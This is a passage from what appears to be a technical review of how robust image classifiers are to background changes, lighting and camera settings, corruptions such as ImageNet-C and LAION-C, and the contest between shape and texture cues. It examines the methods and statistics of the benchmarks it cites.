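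Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading backgrounds, and for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one that made the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect background did this for 52% of non-insect objects. The 87.5% figure counts an object if any of the backgrounds tried misled the classifier, so it can only rise as more are tried, and it does not estimate how often ordinary backgrounds mislead the classifier.

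Newer models do much better on these images. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) report that a large CLIP model classified 91.9% of the random-background images correctly.

### Separating the background from the editing

Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of the original photographs, 85% of the versions with a background from another photograph of the same class, and 75% of the versions with a background from a random class. Accuracy falls by 20 points, but only the 10-point fall between the two edited versions measures reliance on the background's class. Both edited versions have rough edges, inconsistent shadows and traces of the old background, so these flaws are unlikely to explain that 10-point fall.

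The fall from 95% to 85% may come from the editing. The new background may also contribute, even though a mallard pasted onto a stormy sea is still on a waterbird's background. To separate the two effects, the tester can cut out each object, fill the hole and paste the object back a few pixels away. If accuracy is then 94%, the editing accounts for about one point of the fall, and the new surroundings probably account for most of the other nine.

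The same 1,000 objects appear in both edited versions, so the margin of error depends on how many answers change. If 150 go from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, the standard error of the gap is

√(150 + 50 − 100²/1,000) / 1,000,

or 1.4 points, and the gap is 10 points with a margin of 2.7.

This control assumes that the flaws do equal harm in both versions, which may not be true. A bird with a rim of blue water around it stands out more in a forest than on another pond. Edits can also introduce misleading clues. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes a photograph of a garden spider on its web. When the researchers replaced the spider with realistic web, the model correctly labeled the area "spider web". When they then masked the area where the spider had been, the model changed its label for the surrounding web to "garden spider". This was a single image, but it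 shows that a mask can suggest an object that isn't there. People can check for visible damage, as in *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), where raters gave edited images an average of 4.86 out of 5 for how well the object was preserved, but they may miss subtler traces that affect a classifier.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied the mismatch by degrees. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet images and pasted in objects from other classes, which they ranked by distance from the original class. The distance between classes i and j is

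D_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖),

where u_i is the list of weights that a classifier's last layer uses to recognize class i. They rescaled the distances from ten classifiers and averaged them.

Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models tested, by 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant classes. The decline remained after Bersch and colleagues controlled for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample of 30,000 images, for visible breaks at its edges. This is good evidence that editing flaws are not the main cause. However, the curves differed when distance was based on a dictionary's hierarchy of words or on a text encoder, so the steady decline holds only for some definitions of distance. Accuracy rose with distance on a minority of backgrounds, more often human-related scenes than natural ones.

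The effect of changing the background also depends on the type of classifier. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tested classifiers built from image generators, which choose the label that best helps the generator reconstruct the image. Changing the background lowered their accuracy by 15 to 19 points, a larger drop than for a CLIP model. The reconstruction error is a sum over all pixels, so a large background can outweigh a small object.

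### Wildlife cameras at new locations

Edited images can show scenes that a user will never encounter, such as a dog on a coral reef. Unedited photographs avoid this problem, but two of them rarely differ only in the background.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used images from wildlife cameras, which take pictures when they detect heat or movement. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. The researchers chose 20 locations in the American Southwest and trained a classifier to recognize 15 kinds of animal, using images from ten of them. They tested it on images taken at the same ten locations on other days and at nine new locations.

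| Images | Error at known locations | Error at new locations | Increase in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 | 115% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 | 140% |

Cropping halved the percentage-point increase in the error rate, which suggests that the surroundings contributed to it. But the error rate still more than doubled, so the surroundings cannot explain all of the increase. The cameras also differed, with some using infrared light and others a white flash, and the animals appeared at different distances and angles. The overall mix of species was similar at known and new locations, so label shift probably explains little. But each location had its own mix, so a classifier could improve its score at known locations by recognizing the place.

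Training on all the available images from the same locations, instead of a quarter of them, raised accuracy on cropped animals at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Programs that find animals without naming the species adapted better to new locations. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, therefore proposed running a general animal detector first and then training a classifier on a small number of labeled images from the new region.

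### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a set of unedited photographs from iNaturalist, in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They labeled the background of each photograph and ran one CLIP model on all the photographs. They kept 45 animal classes for which the model's accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. For each class, photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the "hard" group. For polar bears, accuracy was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass.

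Over all classes, this model's accuracy fell by 30.2 points from the easy group to the hard one. Accuracy also fell by 9.4 to 24.2 points for 20 other CLIP models, so the problem isn't limited to the model used to select the images. The 30.2-point figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best and worst backgrounds using the same model's results, which partly reflect chance. Models trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy, but this doesn't show that they rely less on backgrounds in general, since the researchers chose backgrounds on which a CLIP model did poorly.

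Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy. Among models trained on the same two billion web images, the drop was 20.0 points for the smaller ViT-B/16 and 10.6 for the largest model. Model size had hardly predicted worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, so this benefit may not extend to other tests.

The photographs in the two groups may differ in more than the background. A vulture against the sky is probably flying with its wings spread, while a vulture in a tree is perched and perhaps half hidden by branches. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by cutting out the animals and showing them on plain gray. The gap for one CLIP model shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of it remained without the background. They conclude that the photographs in the hard group may be harder to classify regardless of background. Another method, which marks the animal but leaves the background visible,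 reduced the gap only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. That result is weaker evidence because the background could still influence the model.

Wrong labels may also contribute to the gap. In their label audit, Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 293 CounterAnimal images have wrong labels. If all of these were in the hard group, they could explain about five points of the gap. The drop on CounterAnimal therefore fairly measures how much worse a model does on these photographs, but it overstates the effect of the background.

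### Cropping away the surroundings

Volkov and colleagues also used the boxes they had drawn for ReImageNet to remove the surroundings of objects. They cut out all 96,051 boxes, which covered a third of the original image on average, and classified each crop separately. In another test, they used only the largest box in each image.

| Model | Whole image | Largest box | All boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
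| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 91.4% | 80.6% | 58.0% |
| DINOv3 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 87.8% | 78.5% | 55.4% |
| SigLIP2-g (vision-language) | 89.0% | 82.2% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 4 (multimodal language model) | 75.4% | 69.8% | 59.7% |

EVA-02 lost 33.5 points when the test included all boxes, and Volkov and colleagues attribute such losses to the removal of context. But small, tight crops are also harder for other reasons. If a computer mouse is 40 pixels wide and the classifier needs an input 224 pixels wide, the program has to enlarge the crop more than fivefold, which blurs it. The mouse also fills the frame, as it seldom does in training images. A tight box can contain parts of other objects, and annotators could recognize some tiny objects only from their surroundings.

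The scoring also changes. On the whole image, a model gets credit for naming any one of the valid objects, but with separate crops it has to name the desk, the keyboard and the mouse. Using just the largest box gives a fairer comparison, and the four models trained on ImageNet labels then lost only about 9 to 11 points.

A third version of the test expanded each box as far as possible without touching another box. EVA-02's accuracy was 77.8%, about 20 points higher than on the full set of tight boxes. Context seems to help, but this version left out overlapping objects and used only 38,628 boxes. A cleaner test would keep the same objects at the same size and cover their surroundings with gray.

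*Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) compared whole images with isolated objects from 80 everyday categories. Simple classifiers built on ten networks kept 32% to 66% of their accuracy when the context was removed. This loss shows that the models depend on context, but it doesn't establish whether this dependence is a flaw.

### Whether using context is a fault

Xiao and colleagues give both sides of this dispute. Most ImageNet objects are easy for people to recognize, so a classifier that fails when the background changes appears to rely on the background more than people do. But people also use backgrounds and may need them when an object is blurred or distorted. The background misled the classifier trained on the smaller set on only about 3% of the original ImageNet-9 images. On about 35%, the classifier was right about the original image but wrong when the object appeared on a random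 background. Xiao and colleagues say that classifying these images correctly requires the background, although editing flaws and the misleading new background may have caused some of the errors.

Context is evidence about a label. As the group sizes in Waterbirds showed, using the background reduces average error as long as the mix of images stays the same. Suppose a camera in a wood where one bird in ten is a waterbird photographs a dark bird. Wherever the camera is, the bird's outline is three times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. The odds that it is a waterbird are 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, so "landbird" is the better answer. If the owner moves the camera to a wood beside a lake, where half the birds are waterbirds, the odds for the same outline become 3 to 1 in favor of a waterbird. A classifier that still uses the old frequencies will answer "landbird", which is now probably wrong.

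Ignoring context lowers accuracy on images with typical backgrounds, and the ImageNet-9 results help to estimate by how much. Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on such backgrounds from 53.6% to 71.5%, but lowered accuracy on the original images from 86.0% to 73.2%. If these figures held in use, ordinary training would give higher overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 40% of the images had random backgrounds. However, the comparison on original images favors the ordinary network, because the other network had never seen an unedited image. If images with same-class backgrounds are used instead of the originals, the ordinary network's advantage is only 2.5 points, and the threshold falls to 12%. To narrow this range, the tester would need unedited photographs with both usual and unusual backgrounds.

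Training a network to ignore context probably lowers its accuracy more when objects are small. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports a larger drop on Hard-ImageNet, where objects fill 14% of the image on average.

To decide whether a classifier's use of context is a fault, a tester therefore has to know how often objects will appear in unusual surroundings where the classifier is used, and whether this could change with the season or a new site. The tester also has to consider how clearly the objects will be visible and how serious an error on an unusual case would be. A driver-assistance system that misses a cow because the cow is on a road has failed in the case that matters most. Similarly, a biologist may want to know whether a species is spreading into new habitats, and a classifier that judges species by habitat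 will tend to miss the animals that have moved.

Some background cues have no value outside the training data. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) describes earlier work in which plant-disease classifiers trained on laboratory images did poorly on images from fields. That work did not isolate the effect of the background, but even if a laboratory background predicted the disease in training, it would not help diagnose a leaf in a field.

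### Making representations independent of background

When context is unreliable, developers can try to remove it before the classifier makes its decision. Last-layer retraining gives background features less weight, while other methods change the features themselves or the input image.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, start from the fact that a vision-language model turns each image into a list of numbers, z, which is approximately the sum of a part for the object and a part for the background:

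z ≈ v_object + v_background.

The method pastes one object onto many random backgrounds and averages the lists of numbers that the model produces for these images. The object's contribution stays the same, while the background's contribution approaches an average that is the same for every object and so carries no information about the class. The model is then trained to produce this averaged list, a, for the object on any background. Training minimizes 1 − cos(z, a), where z is the model's list for a given image. This quantity is zero when z and a point in the same direction.

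The method achieved worst-group accuracy above 90% on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had its usual background. However, an earlier training stage had already included birds on random backgrounds. The images in that stage also came from the same collections of birds and places as Waterbirds, which makes the test easier. To check how much this exposure helped, Zaazou and Thomas trained a second model on the same images using ordinary training, and it did worse.

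Zaazou and Thomas also replaced the averaged lists with two arbitrary ones, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds. Worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on edited images, but it fell as low as 11.7% on real photographs. A model can learn to ignore the backgrounds in edited images and lose most of its ability to recognize real objects, so a test of background independence should include unedited photographs. Zaazou and Thomas used some from CounterAnimal and report that the full method also works on them.

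Another approach is to crop the image around the object automatically. *A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) found that small image models often focus on the main object better than large ones trained in the same way. On images of birds, the smallest model in one family placed 76.7% of its attention inside the box around the bird, compared with 57.7% for the largest. The paper's method therefore uses a small model to choose the crops and a larger one to classify them. With a CLIP model as the classifier, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 46.9% to 64.5%. But on a set of animal photographs where a large model already did well on whole images, accuracy on the worst class fell from 75.9% to 70.8%.

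Cropping and masking work only if the program finds the right object. Rubinstein and colleagues raised a CLIP model's accuracy on the random-background images of ImageNet-9 from 91.9% to 95.2% by masking everything except the object, but they used the correct label to choose the mask. When the program chose the mask without the label, accuracy was 88.6%, lower than with no mask.

The layer at which a network is corrected may also matter. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) ran a network on an image with and without a cue such as the background. They then replaced the values at the cue's location with those from the run without the cue, one layer at a time. This largely reversed the cue's effect on the answer in early layers, but often not in later ones, because the cue's influence had already spread to other parts of the network. They therefore propose choosing, for each image, a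 layer early enough for a local correction to work.

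## Testing changes of brightness, noise and texture

Changes of brightness, noise and texture alter the object's own pixels, unlike a change of background. Testers can use software to apply these changes to any labeled image. However, the simulated changes often differ from those a camera produces, and many of them now appear in the training data of models trained on web images.

### Three ways to make an image brighter

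A tester can brighten an image by adding a constant to every pixel value, by letting the camera collect more light or by changing the light in the scene. The results differ because image files store encoded values, not amounts of light. In the usual encoding, sRGB, a pixel that receives a share L of the maximum light gets the value

V = 1.055 · L^(1/2.4) − 0.055,

with a separate rule for the very darkest tones. If the light doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the stored value rises from about 0.48 to 0.67. For a dark pixel whose light doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, it rises only from 0.10 to 0.15.

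If the tester adds a constant 0.18 to both pixels, the first again ends up near 0.67, but the dark one rises to 0.28, the value it would have if it had received more than six times as much light. Shadows turn gray, which doesn't happen when a camera doubles the exposure.

Pixel values have a maximum, so raising the exposure can erase differences between bright surfaces. Two surfaces with light levels of 0.6 and 0.9 have stored values of 0.80 and 0.95. Doubling the exposure takes both past the maximum, so the camera records 1 for each. A white gull against a bright cloud can lose its outline this way, and darkening the file afterwards turns both the same gray without restoring the outline.

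Brightening a file in software also leaves out the side effects of a longer exposure, a wider aperture or a higher sensor sensitivity (ISO) described earlier, such as motion blur and noise. A change of light in the scene is even harder to imitate. A lamp moved overhead casts new shadows, and how much each surface brightens depends on the direction it faces, so no single formula for pixel values can reproduce the effect.

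ImageNet-C, the best-known set of corrupted images, uses the simplest method, which is to add a constant to every pixel's brightness. Its public code converts each image to hue, saturation and value, where the value is the largest of a pixel's three color channels. The code adds 0.1 to the value at the lowest severity and 0.5 at the highest, and caps the result at 1. It never darkens an image, so a good brightness score is no evidence that a wildlife camera's classifier will work at dusk. To test for dusk, a tester can convert the stored pixel values back to light intensities, multiply them by 1/2, 1/4 and so on, add the noise that the sensor would produce at that level, and encode the result again.

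### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from ImageNet's validation images with 15 types of corruption:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type of corruption has five severities, which makes 75 versions of every image and 3.75 million images in all. Some corruptions also vary at random from image to image, such as the shape of the fog. All the files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage.

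To summarize the results, the tester first adds up a classifier's error rates E over the five severities s of a corruption c and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, the 2012 network:

CE_c = Σ_s E_(s,c) / Σ_s E_(s,c)^AlexNet.

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these 15 ratios. Dividing is meant to adjust for differences in difficulty, since fog hides an object more than added brightness does. But it also changes how much each mistake counts, as the published figures for AlexNet and ResNet-50 show.

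| Corruption | AlexNet, average error | ResNet-50, CE | ResNet-50, average error | Rise in mCE per extra point of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83% | 77% | 0.072 |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 89% | 74% | 0.081 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66% | 54% | 0.081 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77% | 47% | 0.110 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | 32% | 0.118 |

The fourth column is the product of the two before it. The last column is the reciprocal of 15 times AlexNet's error. An extra point of error on brightened images raises the mCE by 63% more than an extra point on images with impulse noise, because AlexNet did fairly well on the brightened ones.

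Dividing by AlexNet's error rate on each corruption can reverse a ranking. Suppose classifier B's error rate is 5 percentage points lower than classifier A's on brightness, 7 points higher on impulse noise and the same on everything else. B is wrong more often overall, but its mCE is slightly lower because 5/56.5 is more than 7/92.3. Nothing about how often bright light or impulse noise occurs in actual use justifies these weights.

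The mCE is also easy to misread as an error rate. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, but its average error on the corrupted images is about 61%, which can be found by multiplying each of the 15 ratios by AlexNet's error on that corruption and averaging the results. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE is the average error. That version is easier to interpret, and a report can print the 15 separate error rates beside it.

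A second score, the relative mCE, subtracts the error on clean images from both sums before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105% on this measure. The corruptions lowered its accuracy by about 37 percentage points and AlexNet's by about 35, but ResNet-50 remained far more accurate.

### Photographs under controlled light

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) varied the lighting and camera settings used to take a picture, whereas ImageNet-C alters finished digital images. They showed 2,000 images from 200 ImageNet classes on a screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with the room's lamps on and off. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. For testing, they photographed 1,000 of the images with 27 manual settings each, combining three values of ISO, shutter time and aperture, and five times each with automatic exposure.

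| Model | Original images | Average of manual settings | Automatic exposure | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 50.2% | 32.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 58.1% | 51.4% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h (vision-language) | 94.7% | 77.6% | 79.1% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 79.6% | 84.3% | 94.2% |

The average over manual settings does not estimate accuracy in ordinary photography, because it gives badly exposed photographs the same weight as well-exposed ones. The longest shutter time is 250 times the shortest, the highest ISO is 64 times the lowest, and the widest aperture admits about ten times as much light as the narrowest. Before clipping, the brightest combination of settings makes the same scene about 160,000 times brighter than the darkest, so some of the photographs must be almost white or almost black.

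More surprisingly, ResNet-50 did worse with automatic exposure than it did on average across the manual settings, including the extreme ones. Baek and colleagues explain that automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that people like, which may not suit a classifier. The set-up may also be partly responsible, since a glowing screen in a dark room is hard for an automatic camera to expose correctly.

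A second dataset supports this suspicion. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, which contains 192,000 photographs of objects that give off no light of their own, taken under six lighting conditions. The objects were printed images, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025). Averaged over 12 models, accuracy was 34.2% with automatic exposure and 21.4% with a random manual setting. On the photographs of the screen, automatic exposure did worse, at 59.8% compared with 65.6% for a random setting. Automatic exposure is therefore not generally worse than a random setting, but it still left the models far below their 90.7% accuracy on the original images. Some of that loss may come from the printing, whose effect the comparison doesn't isolate.

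Light and camera settings also interact. In the 2024 study, switching the lamps off changed the accuracy of the four models compared by 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure, and by as much as 18.2 points with a fixed manual setting. A test that varies only the light or only the camera settings misses this interaction.

The 2025 team also wrote a program, Lens, that chooses the camera setting to suit the classifier. It photographs a scene with several settings and keeps the picture on which the classifier is most confident. With all 27 settings, average accuracy on the printed images rose from 34.2% to 59.8%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Lens chooses from 27 pictures and automatic exposure takes only one. Lens does not need the correct labels, though, so a real device could use it. Taking all 27 pictures took 2.4 seconds. Using only the 18 fastest settings cut this to 0.16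 seconds and kept some of the gain.

Some of the pictures that Lens selected were so dark or so bright that people would struggle to see the details. A tester who throws out photographs that look bad may therefore remove some that the classifier handles well. It is safer to test the classifier with the camera and exposure program it will be used with.

In a clinic, the camera, the room and the staff all affect the result. Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed nurses in Thailand using a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Many clinics had no room that the nurses could darken properly, and poor lighting spoiled some photographs. The program rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade, and patients whose images were rejected could face another trip to see a specialist.

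Accuracy on accepted images does not measure this problem. A program that is right about 95% of the images it accepts but refuses 21% of all images gives a correct answer for only 75% of the total. A report on such a system should therefore include both the refusal rate and the accuracy for each lighting condition.

### LAION-C

When Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019, most classifiers were trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, which included little fog or heavy noise. Li, Klein and colleagues argue in *LAION-C* (2025) that this no longer holds for models trained on web-scale data. They searched LAION, a collection of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and badly compressed pictures. A model trained on such pictures may do well on ImageNet-C because its training data contained similar damage, just as training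 on drawings helped CLIP classify drawings.

Li and colleagues designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web, each with five severities:

- Mosaic replaces the image with a grid of small pictures, each chosen because its average color matches that part of the original. The grid grows from 4 × 4 to 28 × 28.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the image sideways, separates the color channels and adds horizontal lines.
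- Vertical Lines redraws the image in short, slightly bent strokes of color.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and similar figures.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard makes alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid lighter and darker.

LAION-C applies its distortions to 273 images in each of 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and chair, giving more than 130,000 test images. To check that the distortions were new, the researchers compared image features from a CLIP model using the Fréchet inception distance, which increases as the features of two image sets differ more. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

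They also point to the lower accuracy on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence, because a distortion can also lower accuracy by destroying the object. The design of the distortions is the most convincing argument, since hardly anyone posts photographs rebuilt from 784 other photographs, although photo mosaics and glitch art do exist online.

The 58 models differed much more on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rankings on the two benchmarks had a Kendall correlation of 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means that about one in six pairs of models appeared in opposite orders in the two rankings.

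Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each person classified 600 images, for a total of 11,400 trials.

| | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical Lines | Geometric Shapes | Stickers | Luminance Checkerboard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 97.2% | 67.5% |
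| EVA02-L | 53.6% | 78.2% | 58.2% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 93.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 65.1% | 45.4% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 80.1% | 54.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 23.4% | 19.9% |
| Average person | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 53.1% | 47.0% |
| Best person | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

The best models did better than people overall, but nearly all of EVA-G's lead over the average person came from Geometric Shapes, Stickers and Luminance Checkerboard. It averaged 77% on these three, compared with 39% for the average person. On the other three, it averaged 58%, compared with 55%. The best people did slightly better than the best models on Mosaic and Glitched images, and they also beat every model on the most severe Vertical Lines images.

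The "best person" in the last row combines the best result for each distortion. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each one. With 300 images per person and distortion, chance alone moves a score of 50% by about three points, so picking the best of six probably makes that row a few points too high. This strengthens the conclusion that models did better overall, but makes people's narrow lead on Mosaic and Glitched images less certain.

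The means also depend on how severe the distortions are. Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or one ordinary model could only guess. Different levels could widen or narrow the gap between people and models.

People and models also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. For a model with 70% accuracy and a person with 50%, p_e is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.5. If they agree in this sense on 65% of the images, κ is 0.3. The measured values were all below 0.5, while identical patterns of errors would give 1.

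At the strongest setting, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and some models still classify it correctly. Li and colleagues suspect that these models use bits of the background. Their answers count as correct on this test, but relying on the background also led classifiers to make mistakes when testers changed it.

### Checking that the task is solvable

A test that everyone fails is a poor measure of robustness, because the distortion may have erased the object. To find out how much information was left, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer (continued its training) on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions.

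| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |

Accuracy on undistorted images fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%, so most of the test images still contain enough information to identify the category. People may use different information, however, so this check does not show that they can still recognize the object.

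The strongest levels of two distortions may be too hard. After fine-tuning, the model was right on 47.7% of the most severe Mosaic images and only 14.3% of the most severe Stickers images. Guessing would give 6.25%. Errors at these levels reflect the difficulty of the images more than the weakness of the model, so a tester who averages over all severities should also report each level separately. The paper's results by severity for Stickers and Geometric Shapes don't average to the figures in the table, so those two rows are less certain than the others.

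The same experiment shows that the test could quickly lose its value once developers train on these six distortions, because a high score would then no longer indicate how a model will handle an unfamiliar one. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train models on LAION-C except to analyze the dataset.

### Models that answer questions about images

Many multimodal language models are never used to sort images into a fixed list of classes, so testers often ask them questions about images instead. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 such models from four families on images altered in 49 ways. Forty-two of the alterations have three levels of severity, and the other seven, such as flipping the image, are either on or off, which gives 133 settings. The questions came from MMBench, where most answers depend on the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which needs more reasoning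 and specialist knowledge.

Across nine of the models, strong darkening lowered accuracy on MMBench by only 1.6 points, while mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Enlarging an image with a crude resampling method lowered accuracy the most, by up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models are more sensitive to changes in spatial structure than to changes in color and tone. They suggest that the models' image encoders, which cut a picture into small square patches, perform poorly when detail moves within and between patches.

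The small effect of darkening is compatible with the large losses on ImageNet-ES. Darkening an image in software keeps the order of bright and dark areas and adds no noise, whereas a photograph taken at a fast shutter speed can lose the dark parts entirely. The tasks also differ, since a multiple-choice question narrows the possible answers.

To allow for questions that a model can answer without looking, Saxena and colleagues also removed the images. The loss of accuracy, which they call visual gain, averaged 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. They then divided the drop caused by an alteration by the visual gain:

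RCE = (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on altered images) / visual gain.

A two-point drop in accuracy removes 4% of the gain from the image on MMBench and 17% on MMMU-Pro. Without this correction, a model that largely ignores the picture would look very robust. But the ratio is unstable when the gain is small. One model had a gain of 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro and an average RCE of −6.8%, which would mean that damaged images helped it. With 532 questions, accuracy differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

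Two of the more striking results need caution. Flipping the images upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points and inverting the colors lowered them by 10.1, but responses were still scored against the original answers. If a question asks what color a car is or which object is at the top of the picture, the alteration can change the correct answer, and a model that describes the new image accurately is marked wrong. The second result is that mild glass blur lowered scores more than strong glass blur. Saxena and colleagues see this as evidence that how damaged an image looks is a poor guide to how difficult it is for a model, but a problem with the glass blur severity scale could produce the same pattern. Inspecting a sample of the blurred images would help to show which explanation is right.

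### Shape against texture

Noise and blur damage an object's surface detail more than its outline, so a classifier that depends on texture should suffer more from them than one that depends on shape. Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, devised a direct test of this dependence. They used a program that repaints one image in the style of another to make pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. An answer of "cat" follows the shape, and an answer of "elephant" follows the texture. The shape bias is

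B = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where the two counts are the answers that match each cue. People followed the shape in about 96% of these answers, but an ordinary ResNet-50 did so in only about 22%.

The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. A classifier that answers "cat" 100 times, "elephant" 100 times and something else 800 times has a shape bias of 50%. So does one that answers "cat" 450 times, "elephant" 450 times and something else 100 times, although its answers match one of the cues far more often. The test measures whether a classifier relies more on shape or texture when the two conflict, but not how well it can recognize an object from its shape when there is no conflicting texture.

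Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on images repainted so that texture no longer predicted the label, and the networks' shape bias rose to about 81%. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted images had an mCE of 69.3%, down from 76.7%. This fits the idea that relying on shape protects against corruptions, but the repainted images also add variety to the training data, which may help on its own.

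A study published in the journal iScience in September 2026 tested the cues separately. According to a report in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz, *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 neural networks of many designs. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories in several ways. Some versions were black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. A third kind filled the frame with many small copies of the object, which kept the details but removed the single large shape.

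None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions. When only the silhouette remained, the networks did consistently worse than people. This test does not set shape against texture, so it is better evidence of networks' difficulty with overall shape than the shape bias is.

An outline is only one source of information about shape, though. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that an object's internal contours, shading and shadows also convey its shape, especially from unusual viewpoints. To include these cues, the study used 120,000 computer-generated images of objects with substituted textures. A network that fails to recognize a mug from its black silhouette might still use the shading that makes a photographed mug look round.

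### Why people can lead on shape and trail on LAION-C

The iScience and LAION-C tests remove different information, which may explain why the best models beat people on LAION-C but not on the iScience test. A silhouette keeps only the outline, without color, texture or background. LAION-C's Stickers and Geometric Shapes leave scattered pieces of the original photograph untouched, so a model can combine the fur in one gap with the grass in another. Luminance Checkerboard leaves even more, since each cell keeps its own detail.

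Mosaic and Glitched images are closer to the silhouettes, because they break up local detail, so the viewer has to piece the whole image together. People did best relative to the models on these distortions. The low error consistency also suggests that the models used different information from people, since models that used the same information should have failed on more of the same images.

Differences in method could also contribute. LAION-C has 16 answer categories, while the iScience study used images from 48, and the main comparison in LAION-C uses the strongest of its 58 models. That selection can't be the whole explanation, because the same models led by a wide margin on some distortions and hardly at all on others.

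Researchers disagree about whether more training will remove the weakness. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that ordinary convolutional networks, which process an image in small neighborhoods, will remain biased towards texture because of their design, whatever data they train on. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) offers a more hopeful result for models in general. It tested people and models on objects whose outlines had been broken into fragments. Models began to approach human accuracy only when they had trained on about five billion images. People recognized the objects more easily when the fragments followed the direction of the outline, and this preference also grew in models as their training data grew.

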